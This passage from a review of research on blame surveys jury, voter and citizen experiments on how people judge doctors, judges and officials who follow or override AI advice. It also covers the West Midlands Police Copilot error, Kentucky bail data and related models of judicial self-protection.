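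More recent experiments on auditing suggest that jurors' reactions to AI depend on what they would have expected of a person in its place. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors considered auditors more negligent when AI, rather than members of the audit team, had chosen which irregularities to investigate. But *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts* reports two experiments in which seeming too close to a client damaged auditors' defence less when AI had carried out the audit procedures. Jurors may see a program as less thorough than an experienced auditor, but also as less likely to favour a client. In both studies, though, the AI did part of the audit, so the auditors were delegating to it more than taking its advice.

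### From mock jurors to real verdicts

Apart from the filmed trial, these experiments asked people to read a short story and answer alone. Real jurors listen to witnesses for days, receive instructions from a judge and then have to persuade one another. Tobia and colleagues note that jurors would normally hear one expert for and one against taking the AI's advice. Such testimony could change jurors' judgments a great deal, since a single sentence about error rates had a large effect in the experiments.

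Deliberation could make the effects larger or smaller. If a court drew twelve jurors at random from the people who judged the brain bleed, and they took a majority vote without discussion, at least seven would side with the patient about 56 percent of the time when the radiologist had used no AI, 39 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 92 percent when the AI had found it. The penalty for overriding the AI would grow from 17 points to 36, and the discount for agreeing with it from 6 to about 18. Real juries usually need more than a bare majority, and one juror who asked how often the AI raises false alarms might change several minds.

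There are still too few real cases to check these predictions. On November 23, Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that experts see few precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. No verdict that depended on whether a doctor had followed or overridden an AI seems to have become public by then. The American Medical Association was already asking for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

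NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received claims that identify the use of AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. English judges normally decide such claims without a jury, so the experiments with American jurors may be a poor guide to their outcomes.

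AI advice may have affected real disputes even though there are no verdicts yet. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that most malpractice cases settle outside the public record, and that those that go to court can take years. Malpractice insurers could look for an effect sooner by comparing settlement amounts for missed findings when the AI had flagged the scan, when it had not, and when the radiologist worked without AI.

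## Do voters and citizens excuse officials who were advised by an AI?

Voters and citizens judge officials without the kind of legal standard that jurors are told to apply to doctors, and they may first hear of a decision after it has ended badly. But if they get angry, the official can lose an election or a job.

Surden, a legal scholar, argued in 2021 that the risk of blame gives judges a reason to follow the recommendations of risk-assessment programs. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to a precise-looking prediction that the judge chose to ignore. A judge who follows the program's recommendation can cite the score as a justification. Surden objected that the score looks more exact than it is, that accountability moves from the judge to the program, and that accountability also moves from government to private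 business where a company owns the program.

The argument combines extra blame for overriding the program with reduced blame for following it, but a judge would face the two in different situations. A judge who follows a high score detains the defendant, who then can't commit a crime the judge could be blamed for. The judge needs the score as an excuse only after following a low one and releasing someone who goes on to do harm. To test the whole argument, an experiment needs both a release that the program advised against and one that it recommended.

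### A drunk driver on probation

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) ran such an experiment in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. They quote Surden's passage, and their story is almost the same, though they designed the experiment before they came across the passage. A judge must sentence a repeat drunk driver to probation or prison. In every version the judge chooses probation, and the driver kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident.

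In one version the judge had no advice. In the other six, the advice came from an algorithm designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts, from an experienced probation officer, or from both. The advice was either probation, which the judge followed, or prison, which the judge overrode. Each of the 2,765 participants, who came from two surveys of US adults, read one version and rated the judge's blame from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal).

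The researchers predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that the judge would receive less blame for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and more for overriding it. They also expected the probation officer's advice to reduce blame about as much as the algorithm's, and the two together to reduce it most.

Participants instead blamed the judge more in every version with advice than without it. Blame rose by 9 percent of the scale (roughly 0.8 of a point) when the judge had followed the algorithm and by about 6 percent (roughly 0.5 of a point) when the judge had overridden it. The discount for following was therefore −9 and the penalty for overriding was 6, so the advantage of following was −3. Participants blamed the judge slightly more for following the algorithm than for overriding it, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

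The source of the advice also made no clear difference. The smallest rise, 5.3 percent, was for a judge who had followed both the algorithm and the probation officer. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less, which is further evidence that blame is not a fixed sum.

The weak point of the comparison is the version without advice, which Ozer and colleagues acknowledge they worded differently from the others. Mentioning a second opinion might itself make readers think harder about whether the judge chose badly, regardless of who gave the opinion or whether the judge followed it. That would raise blame in all six versions with advice, and it could hide a small reduction in blame for following advice. It would matter less when comparing judges who followed advice with judges who overrode it.

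The effects were small, and the advice did not affect whether participants would vote for the judge. Voters may care so much about a pedestrian's death that they give little weight to the sources the judge consulted.

These participants were much more forgiving of overriding the advice than the jurors who judged radiologists. This may be because a recommendation of prison rests on a prediction about the future, while a brain bleed flagged by an AI is already on the scan. People may accept that a sensible judge could disagree with a prediction.

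The experiment may also understate the penalty in a real election, because participants read only one neutral sentence about the algorithm's recommendation. Surden worried about a public backlash, in which an opponent could repeat the risk score in every advertisement until polling day.

### A second try

In March 2022 the researchers repeated three of the versions (no advice, following the algorithm and overriding it) with 1,423 people. Blame again rose in both versions with advice, but the increases were smaller and neither was statistically significant. Blame also did not differ significantly between following and overriding the algorithm.

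The study could still have missed a small effect. The published figures imply that following the algorithm raised blame by about 2.6 percent of the scale. If the three groups were about equal in size and people's answers varied as much as in the first study, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points either way. The true effect could then range from a 1.5-point drop in blame to a rise of nearly 7 points.

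In Leib and colleagues' experiment, evaluators who paid to punish selfish people punished them less if they had followed advice, by about 5 percent of the scale. A judge who follows an AI's advice may also be blamed a little less, but the reduction would probably be smaller, because the selfish people had given in to somebody's encouragement, whereas a large part of a judge's job is to decide independently.

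The researchers kept only the 40 percent of participants who passed an attention check. This makes the answers more reliable, but the participants who failed may be more like the many voters who skim the news.

### Trust in experts and the duty to judge

An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions among different people. The second study also measured how much participants trusted seven kinds of experts. This trust made almost no difference to blame when the judge decided without advice. When the judge overrode the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most gave about 33 percent more blame than those who trusted them least. When the judge followed the algorithm, they gave about 17 percent less, though this difference could be due to chance.

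Only the participants who trusted experts most, a minority, blamed a judge who overrode the algorithm more than one who had no advice. Most of the others apparently thought that a judge could reasonably reject an expert's opinion. Surden's warning may therefore apply to only a minority of voters. A judge in a district where people trust experts would have more reason to fear overriding an algorithm than a judge elsewhere.

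Researchers can't randomly assign trust in experts, though, so the pattern could come from something else that trusting people share. In the first study, participants who identified more strongly with the Republican Party blamed the judge more, whether the judge followed the algorithm or overrode it.

Some participants seem to have felt that a judge who followed the algorithm had stopped doing the job. The researchers asked whether the decision reflected the judge's evaluation or the adviser's, and whose it should have reflected. Participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and those who said this blamed the judge more. In their comments, participants often stressed that the decision belongs to judges because "they hold the office".

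This fits the idea that observers expect decision-makers to judge for themselves, which would explain why following advice did not help. The researchers estimated that this opinion accounted for about 66 percent of the effect of following the algorithm. They found little evidence that people forgive mistakes less because they expect more accuracy from a judge who has an algorithm.

Ozer and colleagues are rightly cautious about the 66 percent figure, which they say was not very robust. It comes from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate opinion. The researchers randomly assigned the versions of the story but not the opinions, so blame may have shaped the opinions. For example, someone who was already angry about the pedestrian's death might say afterwards that the judge should have thought harder. The total effect of following the algorithm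 was also too small to be statistically significant, so 66 percent is a share of something that may be close to zero.

They still conclude that judges should be able to explain why an algorithm influenced them. They criticise the judge in *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a case about a risk-assessment program, for merely repeating the program's conclusion. Lima and colleagues found that ordinary explanations from an AI left blame unchanged, but a judge who named the facts in the file that supported the recommendation would show voters that someone had read it.

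The radiology experiments give some reason to think this would work, since jurors were more lenient with a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's answer. Nobody seems to have tested it with voters. A simple test would compare how much people blame the judge when the story includes a sentence giving the judge's reasons for agreeing with the algorithm and when it doesn't.

### When citizens blame an institution

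People who receive the wrong tax bill or lose a benefit often don't know which official decided their case, so they blame the government or the department. Experiments in China and the Netherlands tested whether AI protects these institutions from blame.

Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Participants blamed government authorities less when an AI, or an official with an AI's help, made the error than when a human decision-maker made it alone. They blamed the authorities more when they learned how deserving the victims were.

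Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands about public services that had discriminated (*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*). Participants held public organisations just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated as when a human had. The researchers concluded that public bodies can't escape responsibility by handing decisions to AI.

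| | Ozer and colleagues | Tao and colleagues | Alon-Barkat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | China | Netherlands |
| Who was blamed | A judge | Government authorities | A public organisation |
| For what | A death after a lenient sentence | Administrative errors | Discrimination |
| Who decided | The judge, with or without advice | A human, an AI, or a human with AI help | A human or an algorithm |
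| Effect of AI | Slightly more blame, or no clear change | Less blame | No less responsibility |

The Chinese result for AI-assisted decisions is the most direct evidence that AI help can protect a government from blame. But it concerns the authorities as a whole, and citizens could be lenient with a ministry and still think the official who accepted the AI's answer was careless. The experiment also compared AI and human decisions without testing whether officials followed or overrode advice, so it can't show whether an official would be safer following the AI's advice.

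The Chinese and Dutch results may differ because they involve different kinds of harm. People may see an administrative error as a technical fault that any new system could have. But public bodies have a duty to prevent discrimination, and citizens may hold them responsible for choosing a system that discriminates, even though an algorithm feels no prejudice.

Dutch participants also had the recent childcare benefits scandal to remember. Tech Policy Press' *How algorithmic systems automate inequality* recounts how the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, using a system that treated low incomes and dual nationality as signs of deceit. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, suggest that the affair made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination by algorithms. It may have done the same for citizens. The two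 experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference mattered without running the same story in both countries.

The Dutch experiment also found that citizens held the public body more responsible for algorithmic discrimination when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. Public bodies might therefore gain some protection from blame by buying an algorithm, even if using one doesn't otherwise protect them. Surden has a similar worry about accountability moving to private business, and Ozer and colleagues note that private companies develop most of the algorithms governments use.

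Making an AI seem more human could have a similar effect. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment that gave some AI systems a name, age, height and hobby. When participants thought an AI had a more human-like mind, they tended to blame it more and, if they had to divide the blame, to give less of it to the company behind the AI. If citizens treat governments as they treat companies, a department could escape some blame by giving its software a human name. But the company's share may have fallen only because participants had to divide a fixed amount of blame.

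### Ignorance, lack of control and condemnation

An official who publicly blames an AI has to say what it did wrong. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), an opinion article in *PNAS*, sorts statements that blame AI into three kinds. The last column of the table applies this scheme to officials, which the article does not do.

| Kind of blame | What people say | What has probably failed | Weakness as an official's excuse |
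|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody knows how the system reached its answer | Transparency | The official relied on something they didn't understand |
| Diminished control | The system left no choice | Human oversight | The official was free to reject the advice |
| Condemnation | The system did something morally unacceptable | The design or use of the system, and the rules for it | The official should have noticed and refused |

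Killoran and Park accept that an AI can't be morally responsible, but they don't think people who blame one are simply being irrational. They argue that public blame is useful evidence of what went wrong and which people to investigate. Complaints that nobody understands a system, for example, suggest that its designers should have made it more transparent. On this view, blaming an AI should lead investigators to the people behind it, which is the opposite of what an official looking for a scapegoat wants.

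Diminished control is the excuse most likely to be true. An agency may say that its caseworkers can reject the software's advice, but require them to justify each rejection in writing and mark down those who reject it often. These caseworkers have some justification for saying that the system decided. This excuse shifts blame to the managers who set the rules, so those managers could not use it themselves.

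Killoran and Park discuss a lawsuit in which a company took the opposite approach and denied that its AI had made the decisions. In 2023 the families of deceased patients sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth. They alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing it was wrong 90 percent of the time. UnitedHealth denied wrongdoing and said that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers had made every coverage decision.

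If that is accurate, nH Predict gave advice in the strict sense, and the reviewers are responsible for how they used it. A company may prefer this defence because letting a faulty program refuse medical care sounds worse than employing people who sometimes make mistakes. The case was ongoing when Killoran and Park published their article in April 2026, so it can't yet show whether the defence works.

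### The football match that never took place

The best-documented recent case of an official having to answer for an AI's mistake involved a ban on football fans. In October 2025, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group decided to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. When the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, the police gave it a written report that wrongly stated Maccabi had played West Ham United in November 2023.

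The mistake came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. In a letter to MPs, the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), explained that an intelligence manager had used Copilot on 5 September to research Maccabi's last match in the UK. That same day, the manager emailed the results to the commander planning the operation, and on 17 September mentioned them at a meeting of senior officers. Nobody corrected the error before it reached the report.

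Guildford at first denied that anyone had used AI. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), he told the committee on 1 December that the false match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told it that the force did not use AI and that the information came from a Google search. He corrected this in writing a few days later and apologised.

The committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. Staff had used Copilot without authorisation and did not tell him at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs had already asked him about AI once, so the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out.

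The chief constable also took the political blame. The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), listed eight inaccuracies in the police report in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, starting with the false match. One interviewee had told him it was "an AI hallucination", a falsehood that an AI presents as fact. In *2026 Statement on the Chair of West Midlands Police*, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood (2026), repeated that phrase to Parliament on 14 January, but said that "ultimate responsibility" for the force's failure lay with the chief constable, in whom she no longer had confidence. The MP Valerie Vaz recalls in *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police* that she asked who had reviewed all the evidence, "AI or otherwise", and signed off the decision, and Mahmood again named the chief constable.

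Guildford retired two days after the statement. He said that the "political and media frenzy" around his position was harming the force (Jacques, 2026, *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism*). He received £57,800 on leaving (Coventry Observer, 2026, *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*).

In August, after Guildford had retired, the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. For the staff member, using AI is part of the accusation rather than a defence, since they allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to make sure that anyone checked the report properly. The IOPC stressed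 that disciplinary proceedings would not necessarily follow.

### How much was the AI to blame?

Copilot supplied a false fact, and the police did not check it. It did not recommend banning the fans, so there was no advice to follow or override. The case therefore offers some evidence about whether "the AI got it wrong" works as an excuse, but it can't test whether officials are blamed less for following AI advice.

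The AI's part in the ban is also uncertain. The safety advisory group first decided on the ban on 16 October, and Cooke found that the police did not mention the false match in their briefing that day. But the false match had been in police planning since September, and the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that Copilot was the source of some of the force's key claims about violence around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam.

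Guildford might have had to leave even if nobody had used Copilot, because there were other failures that AI could not explain. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had affected how the police assessed Maccabi's fans. The police did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community early enough, and an officer disposed of handwritten notes from a meeting with Dutch police. The committee could not rule out political pressure from local councillors, as The Independent reported in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs*.

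Most of the public blame went to the police, although the safety advisory group had relied mainly on their recommendation. The committee criticised the group for not challenging the evidence, and recommended that elected politicians should no longer sit on such groups. This resembles Bartling and Fischbacher's game, in which receivers mainly punished the person who had made the unfair choice. A police force can be an effective scapegoat because it has a leader who can resign, but the police had no comparable way to pass the blame on to Copilot.

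That contrast is only suggestive, because the police had also given MPs false information about how the mistake happened. Observers may have been punishing the denials as much as the error. A chief constable who had admitted in December that the force had used Copilot, withdrawn the claim and apologised might have faced much less criticism.

### The excuses that nobody hears about

The Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021, although ministers had to answer for much more than an algorithm. As in Birmingham, the public still held the people in charge responsible even though software was involved.

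But famous scandals are a biased sample of the times when officials have blamed a computer. If a benefits clerk tells an angry claimant that the system made a mistake, and the claimant accepts this, no newspaper reports it and no committee investigates. The cases that become public are mostly those where the excuse failed or the harm was too great for any excuse to work. We can learn from them that blaming an AI does not reliably save a senior official in a national scandal, but not how often it works for a junior official after an ordinary mistake.

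A public scandal also lacks a comparison. The experiments with the judge could hold everything constant except the advice, but there is no otherwise identical West Midlands Police case in which a careless officer, rather than Copilot, produced the false match. It is therefore impossible to say whether the AI made Guildford's position slightly better, slightly worse or no different.

Complaints records could fill part of this gap, because ombudsmen and benefits agencies keep files on ordinary mistakes that never reach the news. Researchers could compare how often agencies disciplined officials for similarly serious mistakes when the officials had followed a program's advice, overridden it or received none. They could also check how often the official's explanation mentioned the program, and whether the complainant accepted that explanation or appealed.

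## Do officials follow AI advice because it protects them?

Voters in Ozer and colleagues' experiment did not blame a judge any less for following an algorithm's recommendation. But few judges will read that experiment, and their decisions depend on what they expect to happen if someone they release commits a crime. A judge who expects a recommendation to protect them from blame may follow it even if they would be blamed anyway.

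### A judge who fears visible mistakes

Albright describes this reasoning in a mathematical model. A judge can set harsh bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail, or lenient bail, which means release without payment. Harsh bail leads to detention if the defendant can't pay. If the defendant pays and then commits a crime or misses a court date, nobody criticises the judge, because harshness looks like the right choice. After lenient bail, the same misconduct looks like the judge's mistake. The expected costs to the judge are:

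cost of harsh bail = probability of detention × cost of detention

cost of lenient bail = probability of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake

The judge chooses the option with the lower expected loss. Suppose that half of defendants can't pay, that detaining someone is a loss of 1 for the judge, and that a visible mistake is a loss of 5. Harsh bail then has an expected loss of 0.5. Lenient bail has an expected loss of 5 times the risk of misconduct, which is more than 0.5 when the risk is above 10 percent. The judge therefore demands money from every defendant whose risk is above 10 percent.

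Suppose that a judge would get half as much blame for a visible mistake after following a lenient recommendation, because the judge could point to the recommendation, and twice as much after overriding a harsh one.

| Recommendation | Cost of a visible mistake | Judge sets harsh bail when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10% |
| Lenient | 2.5 | 20% |
| Harsh | 10 | 5% |

A defendant with a 15 percent risk has to pay if there is no recommendation but goes free if the recommendation is lenient. A defendant with a 7 percent risk goes free if there is no recommendation but has to pay if the recommendation is harsh. The judge's estimate of the danger doesn't change. The judge expects half the usual blame if a release goes wrong after a lenient recommendation (a following discount) and twice the usual blame if it goes wrong after a harsh one (an overriding penalty). Observers may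 not agree with either expectation.

Albright supports the last row with anecdotes. The district attorney of Milwaukee faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a defendant who then committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the defendant's risk assessment. A school therapist asked about a program that flags patients at risk, "you're just going to let them go?"

### What happened in Kentucky

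Albright tested the second row with Kentucky's bail decisions. Within 24 hours after an arrested person arrives in jail, a court officer phones a judge, describes the case and gets a decision in a few minutes. Before June 2011, the officer could choose whether to tell the judge the defendant's risk level, which was low, moderate or high. After that, the officer had to report it, and a new law recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

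The law required a large change, because about 90 percent of cases were at low or moderate risk but judges had been setting lenient bail in only 32 percent of all cases. Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. She left out offences for which the law also required police to issue a citation instead of arresting people, since those cases would have largely disappeared from the later data.

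Albright found that after the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose from 31 percent to about 46 percent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. We would expect this pattern if a recommendation makes mistakes less harmful to the judge. If a recommendation mattered only because of the prediction behind it, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk level.

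High-risk defendants differ from the rest in many ways, so Albright also compared defendants with nearly identical scores. A score of 13 counted as moderate and a score of 14 as high, and under the law only a score of 13 brought a lenient recommendation. Before the law, judges already set lenient bail 6.5 percentage points more often just below this line than just above it, perhaps because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and fewer defendants below the line had felony convictions. Both differences remained after the law, but the gap grew to 12.7 points, so the extra 6.2 points are an estimate of the recommendation's effect. Judges set lenient bail for only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent.

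Some of the effect may have come from new information rather than the recommendation, because the law also made officers report the risk level, which some judges may have been hearing for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. Crossing that line changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. The ratio of 0.8 suggests that judges had already considered the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. By her calculation, the other 20 percent could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, an increase of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line.

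The true range is wider than this, because the calculation treats each estimate as exact and there were less than three months of cases from before the law. But a simpler check supports the conclusion. A judge learns almost nothing new from a "low risk" rating when someone with no risk factors is charged with a minor offence, yet lenient bail in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

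### Were the judges protecting themselves?

The Kentucky figures are strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions even when the prediction stays the same, but weaker evidence of the motive. Albright's data don't show whom the public blamed or what judges expected, and she assumes in her model that judges care about their reputations. Several other motives could have led to the same increase in lenient bail.

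Kentucky's recommendation came from a state law, and judges may have followed it because they think they should respect what legislators want. If the recommendation did protect them from blame, the protection came mostly from the legislature. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". As an example of judges using such an excuse, she cited judges in New York who said they released people only because the law forced them to. A company's risk program has much less authority than a legislature, so Kentucky's result may not apply to such programs.

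Overriding also required a reason. A two-word reason takes little effort, but on a call that lasts a few minutes, judges may take whichever option needs no explanation. Having to give the reason to a court officer could also make a judge feel exposed, which would be closer to the motive Albright has in mind.

The recommendation may even have changed what judges believed about risk. They heard only a label and weren't told what share of "moderate" defendants got into trouble. A judge who learned that legislators wanted these defendants released might reasonably conclude that "moderate" was less dangerous than it sounded. This explanation works less well for defendants with no risk factors and a minor charge, whom judges already knew to be safe.

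Lenient bail rose by 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13, which is consistent with two explanations. Albright expected this pattern if the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges. But it would probably also have appeared if judges had simply understood the law as a request to use less money bail.

Albright's wording has become more cautious. In a March 2024 draft, Albright put the increase at 50 percent and suggested that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover". In the April 2025 version, Albright reduced the estimate to 30 to 40 percent and referred to lower liability. In the abstract of a later version, Albright says only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". That could include blame, but also the trouble of giving a reason or the discomfort of going against the legislature.

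Two other studies that Albright cites have the same limitation. Release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after its risk tool stopped recommending release, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Research on sentencing guidelines found that errors in calculating the recommended sentence led judges to give longer or shorter sentences. Such an error contains no useful information, but a judge who doesn't know about it might follow the recommendation either to avoid blame or because it seems right.

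### Forgiveness for following or fear of overriding

Even if Kentucky's judges were protecting themselves, they may not have expected less blame for following the recommendation. In the worked example, a lenient recommendation raised the threshold from 10 to 20 percent by halving the judge's loss from a visible mistake. Suppose instead that this loss stays at 5, but the loss from detaining someone against the recommendation rises from 1 to 2. The expected loss from harsh bail is now 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the threshold is again 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent, so the judge behaves the same way without a following discount.

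McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a model entirely on this second idea. Their decision-maker suffers an extra personal cost for being wrong against a recommendation and gets no relief for being wrong in agreement with it. Applied to a judge, the thresholds for detaining someone are:

no recommendation: D ÷ (D + R)

recommendation to release: (D + x) ÷ (D + x + R)

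recommendation to detain: D ÷ (D + R + y)

D is the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved, and R is the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend. Making the first mistake against advice adds x to its cost, and making the second against advice adds y. If D is 1 and R is 9, a judge who faces no extra costs detains anyone above a 10 percent risk. An x of 1.25 raises the threshold to 20 percent when the advice is to release, and a y of 10 lowers it to 5 percent when the advice is to detain. The worked example of Albright's model gives the same thresholds, so we can't tell from records of judges' decisions whether judges expect a discount for following advice or a penalty for overriding it.

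McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why a mistake might be worse for an official who made it by overriding a recommendation. One is institutional, since overriding a recommendation may lead to an audit or a public backlash. The other is psychological, and would affect even a judge whom nobody was watching. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and if they treat the recommended action as their starting point, a mistake made by departing from it feels like a loss.

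The psychological reason may be especially important when the AI recommends leniency. The public can't see which detentions were needless, so it can't blame a judge for them. If something deters a judge from overriding a lenient recommendation, it must be the judge's own conscience or someone who objects to the override itself, such as a superior who counts overrides.

### How long the effect lasted

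The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. But Stevenson and Doleac (2018) measured how many low- and moderate-risk defendants were released before trial by any route, and found an increase of only 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent. That rate fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

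The figures can all be correct because they measure different things. Albright's estimate is about the type of bail, and a large change in bail can produce a small change in the number of people in jail, because many defendants who left without paying would probably have paid and left anyway.

The decline is harder to explain. If judges followed the recommendation because they believed it protected them, they should have kept following it for as long as they believed that. They may have stopped believing it after some releases ended badly. But a new law may also lose influence as judges get used to it, and the release rate depends partly on who gets arrested and who can afford bail.

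Stevenson and Doleac also found that the median judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without payment, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70 percent without payment and others almost none, although the same law applied to all of them. If the law offered protection, most judges did not find it sufficient in most cases. Money bail was still the safer choice for a cautious judge, because it could not lead to a visible mistake. A judge whose threshold rose from 2 to 4 percent would be twice as tolerant of risk but would still demand money from most defendants.

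The result was similar in Virginia, which adopted a tool to identify people convicted of nonviolent crimes who could safely avoid prison or jail. Judges sent 34 percent of eligible offenders to alternatives before the change and 33 percent afterwards. Stevenson and Doleac accept that risk scores could in theory give lenient judges "political cover". In both states, however, the advice was lenient and judges had reason to fear seeming soft on crime.

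### Judges before an election

Self-protection should be easier to detect when the risk of blame changes but the advice stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges around competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

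This is better evidence of self-protection than the Kentucky study, because an approaching election doesn't make an algorithm more accurate. If judges had followed the recommendations only because they believed them, they should have followed them equally often in every month.

Judges may still have been responding to the election more than to the algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to give harsher sentences as re-election approaches. A judge who became harsher towards everyone would detain more high-risk defendants, and so would seem to follow the algorithm more closely. Recommendations to release could help distinguish the two explanations, because harsher judges would override more of them before an election, while judges who wanted the algorithm to protect them from blame would override fewer.

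Earlier work by the same researchers, which Albright cites, found that judges became harsher after the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. This suggests that public attention alone can make judges more cautious. So the evidence that judges protect themselves from blame is fairly strong, but it is less clear that they use algorithms to do it.

### Officials who did not mention blame

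Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, expected to find that officials use algorithms to protect themselves from blame, but none of the six people they interviewed gave this as a reason. They studied Eau Claire County in Wisconsin, where courts use a 137-question risk assessment called COMPAS. The interviewees, who included lawyers, administrators and senior public officials, praised the tool for reducing uncertainty. One compared deciding without it to throwing darts at a board.

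The interviewers did not ask about blame directly. They asked what had changed since the county introduced COMPAS, and they acknowledge that interviewees may have kept quiet about a motive that sounds selfish. Most of the interviewees had helped to decide whether and how the county would use such tools, which gave them a reason to describe the results favourably. Six interviews in one enthusiastic county can show that officials value the information, but they cannot show that protection from blame is unimportant to them.

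Some of the answers could fit either motive. One interviewee said that after using the tool, officials could at least say "with a clear conscience" that they had used the information available. The interviewee may have been talking only about conscience, or may also have been thinking about how officials would explain a bad outcome to somebody else. Prosecutors became more willing to offer lighter terms to people whom COMPAS rated low-risk. This may be because they had learned who was dangerous, or because they now had a document to support a lenient decision.

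Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people rely on algorithms too readily. Participants in the Netherlands imagined being on a school board that had to end the contract of one of three teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score out of 10 predicting future performance, which was supposedly 95 percent accurate. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human experts had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe. The table shows how many ended the contract of the teacher with the lowest score.

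| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people rejected the score, whether it came from an algorithm or from human experts. The civil servants, who took part in February 2021, followed the algorithm significantly less often than the human experts. The Dutch government had just resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and could easily be due to chance (6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the human experts).

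These experiments are good evidence against the idea that officials defer to computers automatically. They are weaker evidence about whether officials follow advice to protect themselves, because no real teacher lost a job and nobody could blame the participants for their choice. The personnel officer's evaluation was also advice, so participants who rejected the score could still point to a colleague's opinion, while a judge who overrides a risk score may have no one else's opinion to point to.

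Self-protection could even explain why the civil servants avoided the algorithm, since following one may have seemed riskier than ignoring it after the scandal. They were also less likely to end the contract of a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan surname than one with a Dutch surname (5.0 against 8.3 percent), the reverse of what the citizens in the second experiment did. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to greater awareness of discrimination, but some civil servants may also have worried about how the decision would look.

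### Tennis officials and the machine that overruled them

Tennis calls are easier to study than bail decisions, because a ball lands either in or out. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) examines the effects of a 2006 change that let players challenge a call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a system of linked cameras. A large screen showed the result to the players and the crowd. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed in 109 matches before players could challenge, so the researchers could measure officials' mistakes in those matches and in 589 later ones.

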